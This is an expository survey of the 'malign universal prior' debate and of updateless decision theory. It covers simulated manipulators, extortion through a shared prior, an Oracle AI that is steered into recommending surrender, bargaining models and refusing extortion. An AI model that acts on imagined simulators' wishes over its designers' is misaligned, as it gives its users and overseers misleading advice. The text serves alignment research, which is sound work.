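Wyeth replies that the description also has to specify when the intervention happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so a target should fear interference less often as time passes. But the decline is very slow, since specifying an arbitrary day in the first thousand years takes about 18 bits, and one in the first million years takes about 28. Wyeth accepts that fear of manipulators could affect a target for many years, especially around important decisions. An updateless agent doesn't benefit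 from the uneventful years in the same way, since it keeps counting worlds that its observations have ruled out.

### Why the prior misjudges where its user is

Wyeth used to think this should not be called an attack. He reasoned that if the best available method of prediction assigns a high probability to its user being in a simulation, the user should believe that too and take the simulators' wishes into account. He partly changed his mind after talking to several researchers at a conference, including Demski, Kosoy and Sam Eisenstat, whose explanation finally persuaded him.

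Anything that makes predictions about a world from inside it must be a physical part of that world, such as a brain or a computer. The universal prior leaves this out and treats the observations as a string that might have come from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The pointer in the true description must therefore use bits to specify that the observations come from the sensors of a thinking being, although anyone making a prediction already knows this.

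Manipulators can avoid most of the bits needed to pick out a decision-maker because they only simulate beings whose decisions matter to them. A pointer to one of their simulations therefore leads to a decision-maker without defining one. Suppose specifying "attached to an intelligent being" in the real world takes 60 bits. A prior that already assumed this would save the true description those 60 bits, but the universal prior doesn't assume it. Wyeth compares the result to an argument for God: it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in others like itself.

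He also thinks the manipulators' advantage, if they have one, is probably not very large. Their world produces intelligent life that spreads everywhere, so a description of that world is also a fairly short way to specify what intelligence is. A program for the real world could use that description as a definition and then search for an observer that fits. Specifying intelligence in the real world therefore can't take much more information than the description of the manipulators' world, which the manipulators' program has to include anyway.

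A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the problem goes well beyond the universal prior. In the reviewer's story, wizards summon a being with no memories to save their world, and it wonders why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It concludes that simulators have chosen to simulate its point of view, and starts doing what it thinks they want. To reason this way, the being has to prefer simple explanations, require its hypotheses to account for its own observations, and be intelligent enough to work out what other worlds are like. Using a different measure of simplicity wouldn't necessarily help.

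### What the manipulators would need

Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he lists many conditions that the manipulators' world must meet. It must have a short description. It must evolve intelligent life without being given instructions, because a program that spelled out what intelligence is could use those instructions to point at the target directly. Life probably has to evolve fairly early, since, as Demski noticed, a late moment may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they must have a lot of spare computing power. They may also have to coordinate with manipulators in other worlds, even though none of them can compute the universal prior.

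The target's world has to be computable and preferably simple, or the manipulators will have to run far more simulations to include it. The target must also be able to reason about the manipulators, which it can probably do only approximately.

How much each of these reduces the manipulators' weight depends on how many bits it adds. Unusual motives add few, as Christiano's one-in-a-thousand example shows. But the manipulators' lead in the invented table was only 10 bits, so a single condition that held in one world out of a thousand would erase it, and a second would give the real world about a thousand times the manipulators' weight.

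Manipulators may find it harder to control a program's output than Christiano's account suggests. The inhabitants of a program can't see what it prints, and one critic argues that they can't work it out either, since the rule for printing is independent of the laws they live under. For every program that prints 1 when they do something, an equally long one prints 0. Christiano replies that the true description faces much the same difficulty, because a rule that happens to read one ordinary camera on Earth is also very unlikely. Xu relies on this reply too. Manipulators could build conspicuous signals for many possible rules at once, and Christiano thinks a simple rule is more likely to read one of those than a camera that somebody put up for other reasons. The comparison seems plausible, but nobody in the exchange counts the rules on either side.

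Different manipulators might also want opposite things and cancel out. Xu doubts that they would, because weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest world may dominate any given decision. If 100 worlds had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and still get what it wants one time in a hundred, a penalty of less than 7 bits. A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that being in a simulation doesn't reveal what the simulators want. Wyeth answers that manipulators may share some values even if they fail to coordinate. Extortion needs at least some shared values, because a target can't comply if it can't tell what the manipulators want.

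Another reviewer of Xu's post points out that, on any computable sequence, the universal prior's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds the true program's by at most the length of that program. Manipulators who keep sending false predictions therefore lose their influence. But this bound doesn't restrict when the losses occur. Assigning the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so a true program of 450 bits allows 45 such mistakes. Manipulators could save them for irreversible decisions. The bound also fails when the sequence depends on the predictions, as it would if people acted on them.

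### Whether anyone could be the target

In August 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the manipulators have no suitable target because the universal prior is uncomputable. They could influence the exact prior, but they live in computable worlds, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it to work out what to do with that influence. They could simulate someone who uses a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly. The manipulators' own program has to run a universe for billions of years before it produces anything useful, so such an approximation would give it hardly any weight.

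Timing is also a problem. Suppose the manipulators simulate a target whose approximation of the universal prior runs their own world. The simulation then contains a copy of the manipulators, who are running another simulation, and so on, with each level slower than the one above. By the time the manipulators see the target read their message, it is far too late to write it.

In reply, a commenter compared the manipulators to one of ten experts competing to advise a government, who can work out what will impress the government without building a copy of it. Manipulators might likewise predict what a target will do without running it step by step. The commenter also defended reasoning about the exact prior as the kind of idealisation that theorists routinely use. Nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail badly however small the error is. For example, models of air flow that leave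 out friction also leave out the thin layer of slow air around a wing, which greatly affects how the wing behaves. The two never settled whether reasoning about the exact prior is an idealisation that fails in this way.

The objection is strongest against a predictor that runs all the programs. A reviewer of Xu's post notes that an intelligent agent would reason about the manipulators without simulating them. Two bargainers could do this too, if their shared prior gives weight to slow programs and they can estimate what such programs contain. The manipulators would then have to guess how the bargainers reason, and both sides might guess badly.

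Later in the same discussion, nostalgebraist raised a different doubt. If manipulators and targets are all in computable worlds and all trying to work out which one they are in, they face the same choice about whether to manipulate. Manipulation takes a lot of resources and makes everyone's prior less reliable, so agents who reason alike might all refrain, which would make the prior safe to use. Another participant thought it more likely that potential targets protect themselves, for instance by refusing to respond to manipulators, which makes manipulation pointless. Both suggestions depend on how the agents make decisions as well as on the prior.

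### Whether the conclusion matters

Charlie Steiner accepts Christiano's conclusion but thinks little follows from it in his 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*). Xu and Wyeth also take the argument seriously but have doubts about its practical importance. Xu allows that it might be irrelevant in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", since any machine would have to use an approximation to which the argument may not apply.

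This is more reassuring about the predictors people actually build than about updateless bargainers. The bargainers would use the universal prior as their standard for judging policies, and a world can affect that judgement if they believe it has weight, even if they never run its program. Manipulators also don't need to outweigh the real world to extort them, since a large enough threat can matter at a low weight.

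In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi claims that the argument for malignity depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. A commenter on Wyeth's post gives an example of this simpler kind of argument, which doesn't involve program length. An agent learns that a typical alien civilisation will run trillions of simulations of it and reward the copies that do what the civilisation wants. If the agent concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in such simulations, it has a reason to comply.

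Matolcsi's simpler version suggests that agents could face the same problem with other priors. But it doesn't provide the missing numbers, because it assumes that the agent should count each copy equally, whereas under the universal prior a trillion copies may weigh no more than one. An agent that doesn't count copies this way needs some other reason to think that the simulations outweigh the original.

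Those numbers would have to be surprisingly precise, since a difference of 20 bits reversed the result in the invented table, but Xu's range for the manipulators' world is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. He compares this with the roughly one million bytes he thinks it would take to specify an important decision made with the universal prior. That leaves plenty of room for manipulators, but it doesn't show that they use it more efficiently than the true description does. The argument is a good reason not to assume that manipulators have negligible weight, but it doesn't justify the claim that they dominate the prior. One of Xu's reviewers asked how many worlds full of manipulators there are among programs up to a given length, and how many people who rely on the prior, and complained that none of the counterarguments Xu considers addresses this. Nobody has calculated either number,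 even for a single reference machine.

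## How a threat in the prior changes an agent's policy and its bargains

Manipulators who have some weight in the prior can pressure an agent in two ways. They can simulate the agent and show it exactly what it would see in the real world, so that nothing it observes counts against being in the simulation. This is a problem for any agent that uses the prior. They can also make threats from a world that the agent's evidence has ruled out, which works only on an updateless agent because it still counts that world when it evaluates its policy.

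Bayes' rule shows why. Let M be the manipulators' hypothesis and R the hypothesis that describes the real world. After an observation *o*, the odds between them are

P(M | o) / P(R | o) = [P(o | M) / P(o | R)] × [P(M) / P(R)].

If the manipulators copy the agent's observations exactly, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. If the sky has two suns under M and the agent sees one, that factor is 0, and an updateful agent can ignore M. An updateless agent never does this calculation, so M keeps its full prior weight in either case.

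### Simulations that match the evidence

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* gives an example of an updateful machine in this position. Humans have built an Oracle, an artificial intelligence that only predicts the consequences of decisions. An alien civilisation is demanding territory, and the humans ask how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. The ordinary evidence favours war, since the humans would almost certainly win and the demands are harmful and unjust.

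But a short simulation of an Oracle answering an important question takes little compute, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It also concludes that the aliens' values are more common among other civilisations than the humans' values are. The most likely simulators would therefore want the aliens to get their way, and would show the Oracle a President who is disappointed if it recommends war and pleased if it recommends giving in. The Oracle predicts that giving in will please the President more, and the humans hand over the territory.

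The threat to the Oracle worked without anyone sending it a demand. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent that holds them, since it sees them as just beliefs about the world. An agent under threat might notice only that it has started to predict disaster for most of its possible actions.

The humans in the story have less reason than the Oracle to think they are in a simulation. A farmer whose planet is about to change hands asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Two parties can therefore share all their evidence and still disagree about whether manipulators are watching, because simulators have more reason to copy one of them than the other.

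### Worlds that the evidence has ruled out

In Demski's example from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), which doesn't need a simulation, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up on Earth and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's. They still reward an agent that changes its policy to earn the reward, even though doing so is not updateful. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where Omega explains the counterfactual mugging and asks for $100.

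The lizards have the same effect as No-mega, the predictor who rewards refusers. Earth and Lizard World have equal prior weight, so the agent refuses Omega whenever the lizards' reward is worth more to it than $4,950, the value of paying at Nesov's stakes. It refuses even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World and will never collect the reward.

This undermines the standard claim that updateless agents pay in the counterfactual mugging. Demski points out that they pay only if nothing else in the prior bears on the decision. Someone who writes a prior for the example can make sure of that, but the condition may not hold in the universal prior, which contains many strange worlds. Yet an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in.

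The lizards' influence doesn't weaken over time either. Demski describes a version of the mugging in which Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same coin toss. On heads, it would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so the agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. A manipulator in a world that the evidence has ruled out could repeat a demand in the same way.

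One reader asked whether updateful agents do any better. Such an agent might go without apples all its life because it believes that a God who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating them. Demski agreed that this is a problem but thought Lizard World was worse. Evidence can count against a hypothesis about heaven or hell, and designers can correct an updateful agent's estimates of what its acts are worth, but neither changes the *prior* weight of Lizard World.

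Simplicity may not help much, because the Lizard World hypothesis need not describe Earth. The lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds at once. If any outcome can matter only a limited amount to the agent, a reward spread over many worlds leaves less for what the agent does on Earth. But Demski notes that the lizards might avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse such muggings everywhere else.

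Another reader thought that limits on computing power would protect both sides. An agent with modest resources has more probable worlds to think about than Lizard World, and lizards with modest resources would have little reason to think about Earth. A world with vastly more computing power could model Earth easily, but its inhabitants would gain nothing by threatening an agent on Earth that couldn't work out what they wanted. This seems right for complicated demands, but the limits give less protection against a demand that an agent could guess from general considerations, as the Oracle did when it asked which values were common.

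The lizards in Lizard World make an offer, but they could just as easily threaten to fine agents that would pay Omega. A fine as large as the reward would change the agent's choice in the same way, as with the two versions of the mugging.

The lizards can fine the agent only if they can affect something it cares about, such as a version of the agent in their own world or the welfare of other beings there. If the agent cares only about what happens on Earth, U(w, π) is the same for every policy π when w is Lizard World, so the lizards cannot reward or punish it.

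### When giving in is the better policy

A small model can illustrate when an updateless agent should give in. The model and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the literature. Suppose there are only two worlds, the manipulators' world with prior weight q and the real world with weight 1 − q. The manipulators demand a policy that lowers the agent's utility by c in the real world and doesn't affect it in theirs. If the agent's policy is to refuse, they harm it with probability f, and the harm lowers its utility by L. If it complies, they leave it alone.

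Taking a world without manipulators as zero, the two policies are worth

complying: −(1 − q) × c

refusing: −q × f × L,

so complying is better when

q × f × L > (1 − q) × c.

Suppose c is 0.1 and L is 10, so the harm is 100 times the cost of preventing it.

| Weight of the manipulators' world (q) | Value of complying | Value of refusing if harm is certain | Complying is better when f exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
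| 0.001 | −0.0999 | −0.01 | never |
| 0.02 | −0.098 | −0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −5 | 0.01 |

When the prior gives the manipulators' world a weight of 0.02, the agent gives in only if they would punish a refuser about half the time. At a weight of 0.5, which Lizard World has in Demski's example, a 1% chance of punishment is enough.

Manipulators can also make up for a low weight with a bigger threat. At a weight of 0.001, a harm of 10 is too small to make the agent comply, but a harm of 1,000 is enough if f is above 0.1. If the agent's utility has no lower limit, some threat is always large enough. If no harm can be worse than 1, the agent refuses at a weight of 0.02 even when punishment is certain, because it expects to lose at most 0.02 by refusing and 0.098 by complying.

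For an updateful agent, the condition has the same form, but q is the probability the agent assigns to the manipulators' world after seeing the evidence. If the manipulators run simulations that match the evidence, q is unchanged and this agent gives in exactly when the updateless agent does. If the evidence rules out their world, q is zero and the agent refuses.

The least certain quantity is f. Once an agent has refused, punishing it only leaves the manipulators worse off, so f may be close to zero against an agent they expect to refuse regardless. The table takes f as given, which is correct only for a committed threatener, one that carries out its threat whatever the target's policy is.

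The model also leaves out what complying does to everyone else's behaviour. Any manipulator that can predict the agent will learn that it gives in, and some may make demands that they wouldn't have made to a refuser. If these extra demands are expected to cost a in the real world, the condition becomes

q × f × L > (1 − q) × (c + a).

With a weight of 0.02 and an f of 0.6, the agent loses 0.12 by refusing and 0.098 by meeting the one demand, so it gives in. If complying brings a 50% chance of another demand of the same size, a is 0.05 and the loss from complying rises to 0.147, so the agent should refuse. A 25% chance would be enough to make refusing better. Only threats that compliance attracts count towards a. A manipulator that would threaten the agent anyway adds its expected harm to the loss from refusing.

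The agent might try to limit its losses by giving in to one manipulator and refusing all others. This works if the agent can tell that manipulator from its imitators. In a prior with many similar worlds, the agent may have no good reason to treat one demand differently from another.

### Two agents dividing a unit

The same calculation can change the terms of a deal between two agents. Suppose, in another invented example, that A and B can divide one unit of a resource in the real world, and both get nothing there if they fail to agree. Their shared prior gives the manipulators' world a weight of 0.02. Each values the resource in proportion to the amount it gets, and they choose their joint policy by the Nash bargaining solution. Without a threat, they get 0.50 each.

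Now suppose the manipulators are certain to inflict a harm of 10 on A, and none on B, if the joint policy is one on which the talks fail. They do nothing if the two agree. A's disagreement point falls from 0 to −0.02 × 10 = −0.2, while B's stays at 0. If A's share is x, an agreement is worth 0.98x to A and 0.98(1 − x) to B, so the product of their gains, which the Nash solution maximises, is

(0.98x + 0.2) × 0.98(1 − x).

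The maximum is at x = 0.398, so A's share falls from 0.50 to about 0.40 and B's rises to about 0.60. The shares shift because A now has more to lose if the talks fail, and the Nash solution gives less of the resource to the party with more to lose.

B has threatened nobody and may never have thought about the manipulators. If the manipulators want B to have more, perhaps because they share its values, they only need to punish A for a breakdown in bargaining. They don't have to name a division. If the evidence has ruled out the manipulators' world, A knows when it signs that nobody would have punished it. It still accepts 0.40 because it has agreed to judge the deal by the prior. If the two had bargained from their current beliefs, they would have split the unit evenly.

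As long as the result isn't negative, A's share is

x = 1/2 − (q × f × L) / (2 × (1 − q)).

At a weight of 0.02 and with certain punishment, a harm of 49 would reduce A's share to zero. A's share also depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. If another machine makes the program for the manipulators' world two bits shorter relative to the program for the real world, the odds of the manipulators' world rise by a factor of four and A's share falls from about 0.40 to about 0.09. If it makes the program two bits longer, A gets about 0.47. B therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a machine on which A's enemies have short descriptions, even if B never deals with them.

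If the manipulators would punish A and B equally for failing to agree, both disagreement points fall by 0.2 and the split is even again. The threat only makes both parties keener to agree. To get something from the pair, the manipulators have to threaten punishment that depends on what A and B agree to.

Suppose the manipulators demand that A and B set aside part of the unit for the manipulators' own purposes, and will harm each agent by 10 if the joint policy refuses. If A and B agree to refuse and split the unit evenly, each expects 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.29. If they give up an amount D and split the rest evenly, each expects 0.98 × (1 − D)/2. Giving in is better for both if D is less than about 0.41, so A and B would cede up to that much. At that limit, each would keep about 0.30.

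| What the manipulators punish | Whom they punish | A's share | B's share | Most they can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Failure to agree | A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Failure to agree | A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refusing their demand | A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The manipulators could get up to about 0.20 by threatening to harm only A or only B if the joint policy is to refuse. Because A and B can adjust their shares, the Nash solution picks the joint policy that leaves the larger total and divides that total so that the loser is compensated. If A were the one threatened, it would offer B a larger share of what remained for helping to meet the demand.

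These results rest on assumptions that favour the manipulators: punishment is certain, complying attracts no further demands, and the threatened harm of 10 is ten times the value of everything A and B are dividing. If the worst possible harm were 1, A's share under the first threat would fall only to about 0.49, rather than to 0.40. The example shows how a threat can affect the bargain through the shared prior, but it doesn't predict how much anyone would lose.

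### Whether a simulated decision matters enough

An agent that is probably in a simulation may still have reason to act as if it weren't. In an exchange with Christiano about his original argument, Kosoy pointed out that copies of an agent outside the simulation have much more influence on the universe. Suppose simulations have 1,000 times the weight of the real world, but the real decision determines what happens to a million planets and a simulated one matters only as much as a single planet. Multiplying weight by stakes gives 1,000 for the simulations and 1,000,000 for the real world. An agent that already knows what it values should therefore choose what is best in the real world.

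Matolcsi thinks the humans in his story went wrong mainly by asking the Oracle for a probability when they cared about expected value. He says that he is probably in a simulation, at least while he writes about simulations, but that he bets almost as if he weren't.

Kosoy's argument assumes that the agent's choices affect its utility much less in simulations than in the real world. The argument is a good answer to simulators who only control what the agent will see next, but it is less convincing against simulators who make threats, because a large enough threat raises the stakes inside the simulation. Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that simulators could reward the beings they simulate with resources from their own, possibly huge, universe. He doesn't think this changes much, because good decisions matter even more to anyone who actually lives in that huge universe.

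That may be true of important decisions on average, but a manipulator can choose one decision and attach an unusually large penalty to it. The objection amounts to claiming that L is small compared with c in the condition for giving in. How small L is depends on what the agent values. Simulators control everything that a simulated copy experiences, so an agent that cares mostly about its own experiences is very vulnerable to threats. An agent that cares about how a whole universe turns out is much harder to threaten, unless the simulators control a large part of their own universe.

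Kosoy wasn't reassured by her own point, because an artificial agent may not start out knowing its utility function. Some designs have a machine infer what people want by watching them. Simulators could show such a machine a "muman", something that looks human but has the simulators' values, and the machine might conclude that it should serve those values. It would then use the wrong values to judge which decisions matter. Christiano agreed that updateless choice removes some of the possible problems but not this one. He thought something like the universal prior plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

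An updateless agent that is unsure of its values can also have trouble with worlds it has ruled out. In a discussion of his post, Demski considered an agent that gives equal weight to a world where rainbows are valuable and one where puppies are. Filling the first world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the second with puppies is worth 90. If only local rainbows or puppies count, the best policy is to observe which world it is and make whichever is valuable there. This has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

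Now suppose that rainbows are valuable in *both* worlds under the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies are valuable in both under the puppy hypothesis. Looking first is still worth 95. But always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that the puppy hypothesis is true. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. The agent acts on a hypothesis that it knows is false, even though no manipulator is involved.

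### Whether opposing threats cancel

Nesov's readers had suggested that opposites cancel in the case of No-mega, and a reader of Demski's post made a similar suggestion about Lizard World. The reader objected that Lizard World affects an updateless agent only if the worlds that reward updateful behaviour outweigh those that penalise it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but still thought it unlikely that everything cancels. He expects that, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid the problem, worlds an updateless agent isn't in will often influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

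Partial cancellation can make quite a difference, though. Return to the single agent facing a cost of 0.1 and a harm of 10, and suppose the manipulators have a weight of 0.02. If a rival group with a weight of 0.01 threatens the same harm for *complying*, and both groups are equally likely to carry out their threats, the real world has a weight of 0.97 and complying is better when

(0.02 − 0.01) × f × 10 > 0.97 × 0.1.

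So f now has to exceed 0.97, where 0.49 was enough before. In this case, rivals with half the first group's weight almost remove its influence. But a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.02 means that the rivals' program is only one bit longer than the first group's. If it were four bits longer, their weight would be 0.00125 and the threshold would rise only to about 0.52.

If the two groups' threats cancel perfectly, the agent can ignore both when deciding what to do. But if both groups are committed to carrying out their threats, one of them will punish the agent whatever it does, so the agent still expects to be worse off than if neither group existed.

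*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes Dai, who thinks that a target of simulations would have a strong incentive to work out which interventions are likely and in which direction they push, instead of assuming that they cancel out. That seems right, since a small imbalance can matter when the threats are large. But to work this out, the agent has to reason about the manipulators, and that reasoning is what lets them influence it.

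The manipulators may prefer to compromise rather than cancel each other out. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano thinks that manipulators whose main competitors are other manipulators are reasonably likely to strike bargains early in their history and avoid wasting resources on the contest. Together they would use only enough resources to ensure that, as a group, they outweigh the true description. Elsewhere, he says he expects them to use their influence for some compromise between their values, and acknowledges that this is a minority view.

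Christiano's manipulators live in different worlds, can't communicate and have different values, so to make a joint demand they would have to solve much the same problem that led A and B to look for a shared prior. If they can solve it safely, A and B might be able to use the same method. Otherwise, the manipulators' demands will be less coordinated than Christiano expects, and rival threats will at least partly offset each other.

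### A fair trade or a tax

An updateless agent that gives in to a threat is following the policy that is best according to its own prior, so on one view there is nothing wrong with giving in. Participants in a forum discussion considered an alien world with a million times as many AIs as Earth, all with the same utility function as an AI on Earth. The aliens will build their AIs a utopia worth 1 if AIs of this kind follow a certain instruction. The AI on Earth could build a utopia worth 10 by ignoring the instruction, and following it might kill everyone on Earth.

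Under a prior that counts every AI equally, following the instruction is worth about 1 and ignoring it about 0.00001, so the AI on Earth follows it. One participant called this a fine trade if the alien world really does have that much value to the agent, and no problem if it doesn't. In his view, the prior's weights are part of what the agent cares about, so anyone who dislikes the result should blame the agent's values, not updateless choice. He was still uneasy that specifying its concern for Earth more precisely would apparently give an agent a better bargaining position.

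Wyeth rejected this view in 2025. He argues that an updateless agent gives up resources in our universe to benefit other universes that, as far as its designers know, don't exist. He therefore considers updateless decision theory malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior. He doubts that an agent that stops updating very early would become powerful at all. Even if one did and could easily spare the resources, he would still count it as a failure, because it would be using them for other universes when its designers care about this one.

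He accepts that capable agents would choose to stop updating for the sake of future decisions, but he sees no strong reason for them to ignore what they already know. He objects to agents that start from a prior with less information than their designers have, and would rather have an agent keep updating until it knows at least as much as its designers.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an imaginary debate on the same question. Demski's opponent says that an updateless agent accepts a worse result in one situation only when it has a good reason, such as a larger gain in another. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Decision problems stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly, but a real agent can't assume this. The opponent then says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, and Demski answers that people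 can reasonably expect someone else's beliefs, or their own later ones, to be more accurate than their current ones.

The trade view is more plausible for offers than for threats. If the lizards give a reward, an agent that changes its policy to earn it does better by its own prior than it would without them. In the model with a weight of 0.02 and certain punishment, the agent gets −0.098 by giving in, −0.2 by refusing, and 0 if there are no manipulators. Giving in is its best response, but it does so to avoid a harm that exists only because someone expected it to give in, so this is no more a trade than the shopkeeper's $50.

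The argument also assumes that the prior expresses what the agent believes or cares about. This may be true of an agent acting alone. But A and B adopted a shared prior because their own beliefs clashed, and neither has to think that the manipulators' world deserves a weight of 0.02. Because that weight was part of a compromise, it doesn't show that A gets something it values in return for what it loses. A's loss results from using a shared prior to reach agreement. The loss may be worth accepting if the alternative is a crash, but A would have good reason to argue about the prior before it argues about the unit.

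## Refusing extortion

The condition for giving in depends heavily on f, the probability that manipulators would actually punish a refuser. The usual argument for refusing extortion is that this probability depends on the agent's own policy. If a threatener can predict that the target will refuse no matter what, it gains nothing by making the threat, so firm refusers should face few threats.

### The blackmail letter

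*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies this argument to a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her target. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect. Suppose the target has received the letter that the program sends when it starts.

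Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she blackmails people who follow either theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer to such a letter. If the procedure's answer is to pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000, but if the answer is to refuse, she never sends it. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. An updateless agent also refuses, because refusing is the better policy.

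The argument requires the blackmailer to predict well, though not perfectly. Suppose the blackmailer has probability e of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A payer always loses $1,000, and a refuser loses e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude the agent should refuse. They say it should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, but a refuser would then lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.

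In general, refusing is better when the error rate e is less than the demand divided by the harm. If a threatener makes the harm ten times as large, a tenth of the error rate is enough to make giving in worthwhile. This is a problem for an agent facing manipulators, who may threaten enormous harms and may have to guess how it reasons, which can lead to errors. Giving manipulators a low prior weight helps, because the agent can then refuse at higher error rates. With the earlier figures (a weight of 0.02, a demand of 0.1 and a harm of 10), it should refuse unless they would mistakenly punish it at least about half the time. If the harm is 1,000, an error rate of about 0.5% is enough to make it give in.

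Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a predictor who can send news but cannot cause harm. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But her policy has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who refuses loses $10,000 on average. One who pays loses $10,990, because she also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites. Updateless agents are therefore fairly safe from manipulators who can only make compliance look like good news.

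Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only for what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in the problem at hand. They grant that somebody could punish an agent in one problem for behaving rationally in another, and that no decision theory is safe from this. They have no formal definition of fairness. Lizard World looks unfair by this standard, since the lizards reward an agent for what it would do on Earth. An updateless agent might reply that both worlds belong to a single large problem. Even so, two bargainers who adopt a compromise prior can't assume it is accurate.

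### Refusing part of the time

Agents who disagree about what is fair would often fail to reach a deal if they rejected every demand they thought excessive. Yudkowsky proposes sometimes accepting such demands in the Ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum and both get nothing if one rejects the other's terms. Suppose the sum is $10, the first player thinks $5 each is fair, and the second insists on $6. The first player would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so gains nothing by asking for more than $5.

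The same calculation works for larger demands.

| Demand | Chance of agreeing (just under) | Demander expects | Other player expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 0.83 | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 0.63 | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 0.56 | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Yudkowsky adds that the other player can't get around this by committing earlier. He also wouldn't retaliate by looking for whatever the other player hates most and threatening that.

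The rule develops an idea from his earlier post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each 8. An agent that accepts 9 while its opponent takes 14 does better than with no deal, but it gives others a reason to offer it only 9. It can safely accept 10 while its opponent takes 11, because the opponent would have got 12 by being fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

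In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the *other* considers its fair share. Suppose two players are dividing $10. If the first thinks it should get $6 and the second $4, while the second thinks $5 each is fair, the first gets $5 and the second gets $4. Neither can gain by claiming more for itself. A critic replied that each player could then leave the other with almost nothing without losing anything itself, so some players would. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a player who shortchanges the other also loses something.

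The Ultimatum rule has a further problem when a manipulator can simulate the agent. The agent has to decide at random, and if it uses a pseudorandom program, the manipulator can run the same program and see the result in advance. The manipulator can then demand $6 only when the agent will agree. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction in another example, where only a truly random coin gives someone a chance of escaping a perfect predictor. An agent without such a coin would need another way to make unfair demands unprofitable.

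### Refusing manipulators in the prior

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that manipulators can influence an agent's prior only if the agent would act on that influence. Simulating everything an agent observes takes resources, so manipulators will do it only if they expect to affect what the agent does. If the agent's policy is to ignore them, they have no reason to run the simulation, so the agent isn't in one. The universal prior would then be dangerous mainly to agents with a bad decision theory.

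According to the commenter, the probability that manipulators have simulated the agent's observations depends on the agent's policy. If the policy takes the simulation into account, this may be more probable than the observations coming from the real world, but if the policy ignores the simulation, the probability is zero. The commenter concedes that this argument requires reasoning about what would follow if the agent's program gave a different output, for which nobody has a satisfactory formal method.

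For updateless bargainers, the argument is clearer when applied to f. The manipulators' program has the same length whatever the bargainers decide, so the manipulators' world keeps its weight in the shared prior. The decision does affect how the manipulators treat the agent in that world. If they would punish only an agent that might give in, f is zero for a firm refuser, and their world contributes nothing to the comparison between policies.

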